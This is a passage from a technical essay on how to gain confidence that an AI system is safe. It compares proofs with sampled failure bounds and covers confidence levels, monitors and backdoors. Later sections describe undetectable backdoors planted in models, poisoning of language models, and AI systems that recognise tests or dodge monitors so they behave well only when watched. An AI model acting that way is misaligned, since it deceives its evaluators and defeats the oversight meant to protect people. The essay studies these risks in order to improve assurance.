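Dalrymple and colleagues' main reply is that developers can include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. They give a simple example. Suppose a proof shows that a system meets its specification for n steps, and the model has at most a probability m of being wrong at each step. (They call this probability ε, the usual symbol for the risk bound.) The system then meets the specification in the world with probability at least (1 − m)ⁿ. The table gives the remaining risk, 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, for a system that acts once a second:

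| Chance the model is wrong at each step (m) | Risk left after 1,000 steps | Risk left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 3% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

An absolute proof therefore becomes a probability bound, often a weak one, once the developer allows for model error. The formula is cautious because it counts every model error as a violation of the specification. In Ord and colleagues' notation, it sets P(X | not A) to 1.

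The developer also needs a value for m, which can't be derived from a proof about the model. The developer can bound m by comparing the model's predictions with the world. By the clean-sample rule, showing that m is at most 10⁻⁶ with 99.9% confidence takes 6.9 million correct predictions in a row. Showing that it is at most 10⁻¹² with the same confidence takes 6.9 trillion, or about 219,000 years at one prediction a second. So even with an absolute proof, the developer may need a sampled bound to know how far to trust it in the world. Omohundro wrote that he would like precise, provable estimates of the chance that a physical assumption is false, but he doubts that the philosophical foundations for them exist yet.

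The formula works better for a model that is occasionally wrong than for one with a permanent error. If q is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the toy model is wrong at every step, so m is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. The developer couldn't detect the error from any single step, because x can rise or fall under both values. To handle this kind of error, the developer needs a model that covers many values of q.

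Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on ordinary testing instead, because testers also assume that future conditions will resemble the test. It is a weaker answer to Hatfield-Dodds, who wants developers to examine those assumptions directly. Outsiders can challenge a model once it is written down, but they may still not notice what it omits. The Castle Bravo designers, for example, had a model they could inspect but left out the lithium-7 reaction.

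Attackers can also look for what the model leaves out. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that treats memory as a reliable store of bits would not rule this out. He wants engineers to model the electronics as well and prove that no program can produce the dangerous pattern of reads. That would stop Rowhammer, but only because people already know about the attack.

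### Watching for model error during deployment

Because some errors will remain, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If the monitor finds any, a backup system takes over. Switching the AI off isn't always enough, because a self-driving car on a motorway still needs steering. The backup should meet a smaller set of safety requirements under weaker assumptions about the environment. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

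In the toy system, a monitor that estimated q by counting how often x rises over a few hundred steps would be too slow, because when q is 0.2, the runs that end in catastrophe take only about 17 steps on average. A better monitor would call the backup whenever x reaches 5. Suppose the backup brings x safely down 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise does nothing. With q = 0.2, the risk falls from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, just under a limit of 10⁻⁹. A backup with a modest failure rate can therefore make up for a serious error in the model, as long as the same error doesn't disable the backup.

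The alarms would also expose the wrong value of q. x reaches 5 in one run in 59,049 if q is 0.1, but in one run in 1,024 if q is 0.2. An operator of 10,000 such systems would expect no alarms in the first case and about ten in the second. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a model this way, by comparing its predictions about smaller and more common accidents with what actually happens.

Monitoring works only if a warning sign appears early enough to act on. It wouldn't help with a fault that sends x straight to 10. It also might not help with an AI system that recognises the monitor and avoids triggering it until it is too late, unless the monitor watches something the AI can't control.

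### When the error chance matters

For most systems that act in the physical world, the critics are right that the error chance δ is a minor concern. A developer who can't rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious model error gains little by reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to zero.

Sampling error is also unlikely to be large, whereas model error can be any size. A system whose failure rate is just over the limit of 10⁻⁹ has one chance in a thousand of getting through 6.9 billion runs without a failure. At twice the limit the chance is one in a million, and at ten times the limit it is about 10⁻³⁰. Because the value of q was wrong, the risk was 3,300 times higher than the figure in the proof, and no amount of sampling from the same model would have revealed the mistake.

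The error chance δ still matters when the model is almost exact. For example, a tester might run the deployed program itself, so that the only uncertainty comes from random numbers the program generates. δ may then be the largest remaining doubt. It also matters when the tester accepts a high δ, such as the 37% behind the claim about a car that drives a million miles, or uses a tool whose real error rate is far above the stated one.

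The chance of error also builds up over many bounds. An operator who samples a new bound every hour for ten years, with δ = 10⁻³ each time, could expect as many as 88 false ones. The operator could instead split a total δ of 10⁻³ across all the bounds, as with repeated attempts at a test, but each bound would then need about 2.6 times as many runs.

Doubt about the model doesn't make the two methods equal in other respects. A proof can cover a whole range of values of q, so it can remove some of the doubt about the model. A proof adds very little if the developer uses it only to get a more exact answer from a single doubtful value of q.

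## What a confidence level means for a catastrophe that happens once

Suppose the world model is accurate, so only the sampling is in doubt. A tester has simulated 6.9 billion runs without a failure and reports with 99.9% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁹. The developer will deploy the system once, and a failure would be irreversible. In the standard theory of confidence, the report doesn't mean that the bound has a 99.9% chance of being true, though whoever has to approve the deployment will probably read it that way.

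### A promise about the method

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, attached the confidence level to the procedure. In the long run, at least 99.9% of the statements that come from a 99.9% procedure will be true, even if the problems are as unrelated as power grids and crop yields. But Neyman refused to give a probability that any particular statement was true once the data were in, because the unknown number is a constant that either lies within the limits or doesn't. He advised people to "behave as if we actually knew" that it did, and added that this had nothing to do with believing it.

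Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, show how a confidence level can mislead in a single case. Rescuers are looking for the hatch of a lost submarine, which is exactly in the middle of the 10-metre hull. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. Half the time they come from opposite sides of the hatch, so the stretch between them is a 50% confidence interval for its position. If the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, the hatch must lie between them. If they are half a metre apart, it lies between them only about 5% of the time. The rescuers have one attempt, and they would be foolish to rely on the 50% figure in either case.

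Similarly, suppose two testers of the toy system each see 6.9 billion clean runs. In one sample x never rises above 5, while in the other it reaches 9 in twenty runs. The clean-sample rule gives both testers the same bound with the same confidence, but nobody who had seen these values of x would trust the two bounds equally.

The error chance δ limits how often a bad system passes the test, which is different from the chance that a system that has passed is bad. A system with a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ passes only one time in a million, but whenever it does, the resulting report is false. If the failure probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, every report that follows a pass is true.

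The statistician Arthur Bowley noticed this gap when Neyman first presented the theory in 1934, and said the confidence might be a "confidence trick". As he saw it, the data show only that either the number lies within the limits or something improbable has happened. Choosing between these requires judging how likely the number was to lie within the limits before seeing the data, which Neyman had hoped to avoid.

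How often similar bounds are true may not give a single probability for this one, because it belongs to many series at once and the share of true bounds may be different in each. It is one of all the 99.9% bounds anyone has reported, one of those this developer has reported, and one of those on neural controllers for power grids. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Morey and colleagues point out that the submarine is an instance of it, because the rescuers can count their interval among all intervals or only among those with bubbles half a metre apart. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which facts to base them on.

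Neyman's reading therefore suits a regulator who will judge thousands of systems and wants a policy with a known error rate. But someone deciding on a single irreversible deployment needs to know how likely that particular system is to fail.

### How a small doubt swamps a small bound

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculate what a degree of belief in a bound implies for a single use. Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − x that p is at most y, and is not willing to say anything more. Someone who is unsure of p should take its average, weighted by belief, as the chance of failure on one use. The worst case consistent with what the expert has said puts all of the belief 1 − x on p being exactly y, and all of the doubt x on p being 1, meaning that the system is certain to fail. The average is then

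(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With 95% belief in a bound of 10⁻⁹, this comes to just over 5%. It would still be 5% if the expert had 95% belief that the system could never fail. So an absolute proof that the expert believes with 95% probability does almost no better here than a sampled bound the expert believes equally strongly.

To bring the chance of failure down to a target, the doubt x and the bound y must both be below it. If the target is one in a thousand, an expert can meet it by being 99.91% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴. Bloomfield and colleagues had seen engineers reason this way informally in real safety cases, aiming for a bound ten times better than required to be sure of meeting the required one. But for a target of 10⁻⁵, the expert would need to be more than 99.999% confident. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express so much confidence, or that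 others would believe them if they did. A target of 10⁻⁹ requires doubt below one in a billion.

The same problem arises with less extreme beliefs. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate the failure probability of a safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave very high figures. The others were about 90% confident that the probability was below 0.01, but their average, weighted by belief, was about 0.01, because even a little belief in high failure probabilities raises the average a lot.

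### Getting from δ to a degree of belief

The x in this formula is a degree of belief, and the tester has only supplied δ. Putting 0.001 in for x because the confidence level is 99.9% is the mistake Morey and colleagues warn about. To get from one to the other, the assessor needs two more numbers: the probability g, before the test, that the system meets the limit, and the chance s that a system which meets the limit will pass. Bayes' rule then gives

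x / (1 − x) ≤ (δ / s) × (1 − g) / g.

If half of the submitted systems meet the limit (g = 1/2) and those good systems nearly always pass, then x, the share of passing systems that exceed the limit, is at most about 0.1%, the same as δ. If only one submitted system in a thousand meets the limit, x could be 50%. The bound on x also depends on s, the chance that a good system passes. The toy system meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ but has only a one in seven chance of completing 6.9 billion runs without a failure. If all good systems were like it and g were one half, x could be as high as 0.7%.

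Even then, x + y − xy is much too pessimistic for a sampled bound. The formula assumes that if the bound is false, the system is certain to fail, but such a system can't pass a single run. Even a system with ten times the allowed failure rate has almost no chance of passing all 6.9 billion. So unless the assessor was almost certain beforehand that the system was terrible, any doubt left after the test concerns values of p not far above 10⁻⁹. If the assessor has 0.1% doubt that the bound is true but can rule out values above 10⁻⁸, the chance of failure on one use is at most about 1.01 × 10⁻⁹.

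Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of improvement for an expert who is sure of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100, but they think it would be harder to defend. That is true when the improvement rests on an expert's opinion. A large random sample can justify it, but only for doubt about the sampling. Setting p to 1 may still be reasonable for doubt about the model.

### A bound that needs no prior

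One can avoid degrees of belief altogether by asking a different question. Before the test begins, what is the chance that the system will pass and then fail when it is deployed? If the deployment is like one more run, the system has to get through n clean runs, with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and then fail, with probability p. The chance of both is

p(1 − p)ⁿ.

This product is small when p is small, because the system will probably not fail, and when p is large, because it will probably not pass. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the product is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is slightly less than 1/(e·n), with e about 2.718. For 6.9 billion runs, the product is therefore at most about 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹, whatever the value of p.

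ε and δ have both disappeared from the calculation. This makes the bound about 19 times lower than the ε of 10⁻⁹ in the tester's report. If a regulator only wants the chance of approving a system that then fails to be below 10⁻⁹, about 370 million clean runs are enough, instead of 6.9 billion.

The bound applies to one use. Suppose a system is tested on n runs and, if it passes, handles n requests in service. Let a be the chance of getting through n runs without a failure. The chance that the system passes the test and then fails at least once in service is a(1 − a), which can be as high as 25%. A service with a billion requests a day would handle n requests within a week.

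It also differs from the chance that a system fails *given that it has passed*. Suppose a much smaller test consists of 50 conversations with a chatbot, and every chatbot that developers submit fails in one conversation out of ten. About 0.5% of them will pass by luck. The chance that a submitted chatbot passes and then fails in its next conversation is only 0.05%, well under the maximum of about 0.7%. But users only get the chatbots that pass, and those still fail in one conversation out of ten.

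The chance that a system fails after passing the test equals the chance that it passes and then fails, divided by the chance that it passes. The numerator can't exceed 1/(e·n), where n is the number of test runs, so for a given n the bound depends on how often systems pass. If one submission in a hundred passes a test of 6.9 billion runs, the systems that pass have on average at most a 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on one use. If one in a million passes, the bound is 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. A regulator with many submissions could estimate the pass rate by counting, without asking anyone for a degree of belief, but the first system of its kind has no earlier submissions to count.

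### The answer from a uniform prior

A Bayesian would describe the uncertainty about p with a probability distribution (the *prior*), update it on the clean runs, and read off the chance of failure. The best-known choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance of failure on the next is then

∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/(n + 2),

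which for 6.9 billion runs is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same prior leaves a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹ that p is above ε. That is almost exactly the error chance in the clean-sample rule, so a Bayesian with this prior needs just one run fewer to reach 99.9% belief than Neyman's tester needs for 99.9% confidence. Perezgonzalez (2017), replying to Morey and colleagues, made the general point that with uninformative priors the distinction between the two kinds of interval may make no practical difference.

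The uniform prior, however, is a strange assumption for a safety-critical system. It implies a 50% chance that the system fails on more than half of its runs, and only one chance in 6.9 billion that it would pass the test. A regulator who saw even one submission in a hundred pass would have good reason to abandon that prior. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative with more weight near 0 and 1, gives half the chance of failure that the uniform prior does. A prior that spreads belief evenly over the powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 gives a chance about 11 times lower than the uniform prior does. These differences would soon become negligible if the data contained many failures, but when there are none, much of the answer comes from the prior.

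Bayesian statistical model checking, which Edmund Clarke's group at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2009, works this way. The user supplies a prior for p, and the tool samples until the evidence for or against the property is strong enough. The output is a statement about this particular system, which Neyman's theory can't provide, but only someone who accepts the prior has reason to accept the statement.

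### Assuming the worst prior

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues note that people make decisions using both kinds of confidence, although the two have "radically different meanings". They prefer the Bayesian kind but think that assessors who are asked for a complete prior have to make up beliefs they don't have. Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*, which grew out of work at City University in London, including *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that p is below some target. The method then takes the least favourable result across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

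Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that p is at most 10⁻¹⁰, and wants to be 99.9% sure that it is at most 10⁻⁹. By the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, the worst prior for a clean sample puts θ at exactly 10⁻¹⁰, where a good system is least likely to pass, and everything else just above 10⁻⁹, where a bad one is most likely to. The number of clean runs needed then depends on θ like this:

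| Belief before the test that p ≤ 10⁻¹⁰ | Clean runs needed for 99.9% belief that p ≤ 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 7.7 billion |
| 10% | 10.1 billion |
| 1% | 12.8 billion |
| One in a million | 23.0 billion |

A very sceptical assessor therefore needs only a few times as many runs as a fairly confident one. This makes it practical to turn confidence in a sampled bound into belief, as long as people can agree on *some* starting belief, even a low one. But the starting belief has to be about a stricter bound than the one the assessor ends up with. Someone who starts with a belief about a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ can't use the theorem to support a bound of 10⁻¹¹, however many clean runs there are.

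Zhao and colleagues would base θ mainly on the track record of similar systems verified in a similar way, meaning the fraction that turned out, after long use, to be as good as people thought. Nuclear protection software has such a record, but a new kind of AI system doesn't, so its developer would have to argue for θ from the system's design or from proofs about parts of it.

Starting beliefs can also matter much more than in the table. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants 99% probability that a system's next 46 uses will all succeed. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 failure-free uses. They then keep only the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of p, and look for the worst prior that matches those three probabilities. The number of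 uses needed rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

In one of these cases, the uniform prior spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1, so 99.99% of it falls on values of p above 10⁻⁴, and a clean test rules out nearly all of those values. The worst prior puts all of the belief at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is low enough for a bad system to have some chance of passing the test and high enough to cause trouble afterwards. This is why *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that uniform and Jeffreys priors may introduce "dangerously optimistic bias" when failures are rare or absent.

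If the system has failed even once, a conservative assessor with too few starting beliefs may never regain confidence in it. Suppose the assessor's only starting belief is 90% confidence that the system has no faults. One failure refutes that belief, and the worst prior can then put p close to 1. The guaranteed probability of future success stays at zero, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad say this shows how little the assessor's evidence can support, and they don't consider it excessively cautious.

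If there are no failures, however, a belief in perfection gives a minimum probability that the system will never fail, no matter how many times people use it. A belief that p is below 10⁻⁹ gives no such minimum, because any p above zero makes a failure likely after enough uses. An absolute proof can justify a belief in perfection within the model, so it has an advantage over sampling even for people who think entirely in terms of belief.

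Recent work extends the method to doubts about the data. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets the assessor doubt that test results are independent. Conservative confidence then rises with the first clean tests but can fall as more come in, because a long run of successes may mean that the tests resemble one another. Simulator runs with fresh random numbers avoid this problem, but records of real use don't. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a real danger. It finds that attempts to use such records cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic claims.

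*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to model checking. It uses the method to estimate the probabilities of catastrophic failure in the model, since there are few or no failures from which to estimate them directly. An exhaustive model checker can then compute a result from those estimates without sampling error, but the result still depends on somebody's starting beliefs.

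### Whether any error chance is tolerable when the loss is irreversible

None of this will satisfy someone who thinks that no δ above zero is acceptable when the loss is permanent. Neyman defended his method on the grounds that errors would be rare in the long run, but there are no further trials after an irreversible catastrophe. A factory that relies on 99.9% bounds can absorb an occasional false one, but if the false bound is about a system that could kill everyone, the 999 true ones don't make up for it.

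This objection applies equally to ε. A *proved* bound of 10⁻⁹ still allows a chance of the same permanent loss, and the harm is the same whether it results from an unlucky sample or an unlucky run of a system that met its limit. Accepting any ε above zero therefore means accepting some risk of catastrophe, and the alternative is to insist on an absolute proof, which doesn't exist for many realistic models.

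In a talk on software risk, Strigini (2023) said that people may accept that "safe" means only a low probability of accidents, but are uneasy about being uncertain what that probability is. He thinks the distinction between the chance of an accident and uncertainty about that chance is often an illusion.

A regulator could instead set a single limit on the chance of approving a system that then fails. If a test's chance of error is at most δ for every value of p, a system with p above ε passes with probability at most δ. A system with p at or below ε fails on its one use with probability at most ε. Only one of these cases applies to a given system, so the chance of approval followed by failure is at most the larger of ε and δ, which is less than their sum.

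Adding δ and ε is cautious, but it puts both in one *risk budget*, to which the regulator can add other terms, such as the chance that the model is wrong. To keep the sum within 10⁻⁹, a developer could set both at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This takes about 43 billion runs under the clean-sample rule, since lowering δ adds relatively few runs. By the direct calculation with p(1 − p)ⁿ, 370 million would be enough, but the budget also works for tests that allow some failures.

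I think this answers the objection to having a δ at all. The objector can still reject a δ of 10⁻³ paired with an ε of 10⁻⁹. Without a more detailed calculation, the risk budget for that pair is about one in a thousand, and ε contributes almost nothing to it.

The budget's weakness is that it controls the risk as seen before the test. After the test, the relevant risk is the chance of failure given a pass, which depends on what kinds of systems developers submit. An assessor can replace δ with the degree of belief x and use x + y − xy, but x is partly a matter of opinion, so a developer with too few test runs could try to argue for a lower x instead. Strigini asked whether the "fictitious separation" between the two kinds of uncertainty might protect the process against some forms of corruption. A budget based on δ keeps that protection because δ comes from the test, not from anyone's opinion.

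Irreversibility also takes away gradual deployment, a remedy that engineers normally have. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting a new type of system with a few units and adding more as the record of safe use grows, so that the risk stays acceptable at every stage. If the sampled bound was false, the operator may find out while only a few units are in use. A developer who can deploy a system only once, at full scale, has no such opportunity and must rely entirely on evidence gathered beforehand.

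### When a regulator certifies many systems

For a regulator who tests many systems, δ is a frequency that somebody could in principle check. If a thousand developers each submit one system to a test with δ = 10⁻³, the regulator should expect at most one false certificate, however bad the systems are. This bound assumes each system is tested once, and it would no longer hold if developers could make repeated attempts to pass.

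The test limits false certificates as a share of submissions, but they can make up a much larger share of the certificates issued. Suppose developers submit 100,000 systems, of which 100 are far below the risk limit of 10⁻⁹ and the rest are just above it. Nearly all of the 100 good systems pass, and so do about 100 of the bad ones. Half the certificates are then false, even though the test has kept to its stated error chance. The consequences are mild here because the bad systems only just exceed the risk limit. If they were at twice that limit, only 0.1 bad systems would pass on average.

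In a later talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of new, properly certified airliner models have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, but that the other 10% have a chance of 10⁻². Someone who boards a newly certified model without knowing which kind it is then has about a one in a thousand chance of an accident on that flight, and almost all of that risk comes from the 10%. This is the same calculation as Bloomfield and colleagues', except that the doubt x is the fraction of models that are less safe, and those models have a 10⁻² chance of an accident instead of being certain to fail.

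Here the bad models are 100,000 times worse than the limit, a gap far too large for an unlucky sample to explain. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly safety assessments can fail. Like Ord and colleagues, they want the stated risk to include the chance that the assessment is wrong. Long service without accidents would then lower the stated risk. Airlines can build such a record because other aircraft remain to learn from after a crash.

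## Whether simulated runs represent deployment

A sampled bound limits only the average failure probability across the mixture of conditions that the tester drew from, so it doesn't cover conditions the tester left out. Airliner tests have the same weakness. If an airliner is 100,000 times more dangerous than its certificate implies, the tests more likely left out the conditions in which it crashes, since an unlucky sample is almost certainly not the reason it passed.

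A low average failure probability limits how common bad conditions can be. If the average is at most 10⁻⁹, at most one condition in a million can have a failure probability above 10⁻³, since any larger share would by itself push the average over 10⁻⁹. This is reassuring if conditions in deployment follow the distribution the tester sampled from, but it does not protect against someone who deliberately searches for the rare bad conditions.

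A sampled bound can still be useful when the simulator differs somewhat from deployment. If no run is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the simulator, the failure probability in deployment is at most k times the bound. With k = 100, a bound of 10⁻⁹ becomes 10⁻⁷. But small differences multiply over a long run. If each step can be 1% more likely in deployment, a run of 1,000 steps can be about 21,000 times as likely, and the bound weakens to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

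### Choices without probabilities

When a world model has nondeterminism, the tester has no distribution to draw from, and must either invent one or find the worst case.

Testers often invent a probability distribution over environments. Dalrymple and colleagues mention *domain randomisation*, in which testers vary the simulated environment at random, as a way to get stronger evidence from tests. In the toy system, choosing between q = 0.1 and q = 0.2 at random at each step gave a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. Drawing one q for each run, uniformly between 0 and 0.2, gives 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Nothing in the model favours either figure, and both are far below the worst case of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

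Finding the worst case means searching over *schedulers*, sometimes called adversaries, which are rules for how an environment might make the choices a model leaves open. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (2017) treats the result for such a model as a range, from the lowest to the highest probability that any scheduler in a given class can produce. A safety claim must use the highest probability of failure. According to *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), schedulers are typically as complex as the system itself and may be infinite. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) searches for the schedulers that make a property most or least likely.

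A random search can easily miss the worst schedulers. Suppose the environment in the toy system sets q to 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the position of x. Only about one random scheduler in 1,000 picks 0.2 at all ten positions from 0 to 9. If the climb to catastrophe were 30 steps long, only about one in a billion would pick 0.2 at every step. The worst scheduler a search finds also gives only a lower bound on how bad the true worst case is, and a safety claim needs an upper bound.

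Whether simulated runs represent deployment also depends on what the environment can see. A device might display a random code from 1 to 1,000 and fail if the next input repeats it. A tester who tried every possible input, choosing each before the code appeared, would find that each one causes a failure one time in a thousand, but someone who reads the display can cause a failure every time.

### One certificate for every q up to 0.2

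A certificate can deal with all these environments together. For the toy system, replace the 9 in the danger score with a 4:

V(x) = (1/4)^(10−x).

A step up now multiplies the score by 4 and a step down divides it by 4, so the expected score after a step is

4qV(x) + (1 − q)V(x)/4 = (0.25 + 3.75q)V(x).

The factor in brackets is at most 1 whenever q is at most 0.2, so the score doesn't rise on average. This holds even if q changes at every step in response to the whole history, as long as it stays within that limit and doesn't depend on the next random draw. By Ville's inequality, the chance that x ever reaches 10 is therefore at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

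Simulating the system at q = 0.1, however many times, provides no evidence about this claim. Simulating it at q = 0.2 gives almost the right number, but applying that number to an environment that keeps changing q requires the argument with shared random numbers, which is itself a proof. Covering such cases is the main practical advantage of certificates for claims like Dalrymple's, which must hold for every starting condition.

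Covering more environments makes the bound looser. If q is always 0.1, the bound is 3,300 times too high, and a regulator with a limit of 10⁻⁹ would reject a system that meets the limit. To pass, the developer would need evidence that q stays below about 0.112.

### A trigger that testing can't find

An adversary might also hide behaviour inside the system itself. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a *backdoor*, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount.

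The firm can do this with a digital signature scheme. It generates a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. It then adds to the program a component that reads part of each application as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component approves the loan; otherwise, the original program decides. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature.

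Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor of this kind exists for every training procedure if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes they exist. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can only query the program will find an input on which the program differs from the honest version. Seeing altered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones.

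Suppose a program fails whenever its input carries a valid signature, and a random input has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of carrying one. A tester who draws 6.9 billion random inputs then has about two chances in 10²⁹ of triggering the failure. The tester will correctly report that the failure probability on random inputs is at most 10⁻⁹, even though the program fails every time for customers who have bought a signature.

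An auditor who reads the code might notice a signature checker, but reading the code isn't enough to detect backdoors in some simple networks. Goldwasser and colleagues also plant backdoors in networks with one hidden layer by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can distinguish such a network from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. A client could therefore receive a backdoored network even with proof that the firm ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, unless the client also controls the random numbers.

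This is a problem for proofs as well. A sound verifier will never certify that a backdoored network is safe against small changes to its input. But if no efficient program can distinguish a clean network from the backdoored one, an efficient verifier that always rejects the backdoored network must nearly always reject the clean one too. Proof therefore avoids false assurance but gives no assurance about networks trained in that way. The developer would have to train the network in a way that makes it easier to verify.

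Nobody has shown that all backdoors are this hard to find. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on some of the data. The backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers, as a dishonest developer does.

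### Systems that recognise a test

A system that can tell when it is being tested can behave differently in deployment without a secret key. Conventional software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the pattern of an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system could subvert an evaluation by detecting features found only in the test environment. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside testers reported that leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that the written reasoning of some models mentions this. Recognising a test doesn't mean that a system behaves better because of it, but a system would need this ability to mislead its testers deliberately.

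A large sample will expose a system that is only fairly good at telling simulation from deployment. If a system misbehaves whenever it believes it is deployed, and mistakes one simulated run in a million for deployment, it will fail about 6,900 times in 6.9 billion runs. To have an even chance of passing, it must make that mistake no more than once in ten billion runs. A cautious system could keep its error rate that low by waiting for something the simulator can't fake, such as a valid signature on a message from a known institution. Its trigger would be much like the one in the loan program, but it could exist without anyone having planted it.

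World models simplify, which makes simulated runs easier for a system to recognize. Simulated cameras produce cleaner pictures than real ones, and simulated people say less surprising things. A proof has the same problem if it covers only the inputs that the model can produce. But if the model treats the system's inputs as nondeterministic, allowing any sensor reading within a wide range, the proof can cover real readings that the model couldn't have predicted. Sampling can't cover that range, because the reading that triggers unsafe behavior may be one in 10³⁸.

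### Trying candidates until one passes

Even without any deception, the system that reaches the regulator is usually one that a search picked *because* it passed. Suppose a developer tries m candidates and keeps any that passes. Splitting the total error chance δ equally among them, much as with repeated attempts at a test, gives each candidate δ/m, and the clean-sample rule becomes

n ≥ ln(m/δ) / ε.

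With a million candidates, a risk bound of 10⁻⁹ and an error chance of 10⁻³, each test needs 20.7 billion runs instead of 6.9 billion, only three times as many. If all million had failure probabilities just above the limit and the developer used only 6.9 billion runs, about a thousand would pass. The candidates can share the same runs, as long as the developer finalizes every candidate before anyone draws the runs.

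Training breaks that condition if the developer uses failed runs to adjust the network, because the next candidate then depends on the runs. In that case, m has to count every network that training could have produced. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, so the formula requires 1.1 × 10¹⁹ runs. Testing the finished network on runs not used in training requires 6.9 × 10⁹.

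An auditor can reuse runs safely by keeping them secret and telling the developer only that a candidate failed. As long as the answer is always "fail", the developer learns only how many candidates have failed so far, so the sequence of candidates doesn't depend on the runs. The formula then holds with m equal to the number of attempts. This argument no longer applies once the auditor shows the developer even one failed run.

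Fresh runs remove the effect of selection within the simulator. They don't help if training has taught the system to behave well only in simulated conditions, because the fresh runs are simulated too. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this as a problem for safety specifications, and it applies equally to a test that developers train against.

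### When the system supplies the noise

Sampling can give a guarantee against an adversary if the system generates the random numbers itself. *Randomised smoothing* does this for image classifiers, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in 2019. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that nobody notices. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label.

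Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the leading label with probability P. If the attacker moves the picture a distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the label's probability can't fall far. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and choose z so that P = Φ(z). After the move, the label's probability is at least Φ(z − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as

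d < σz.

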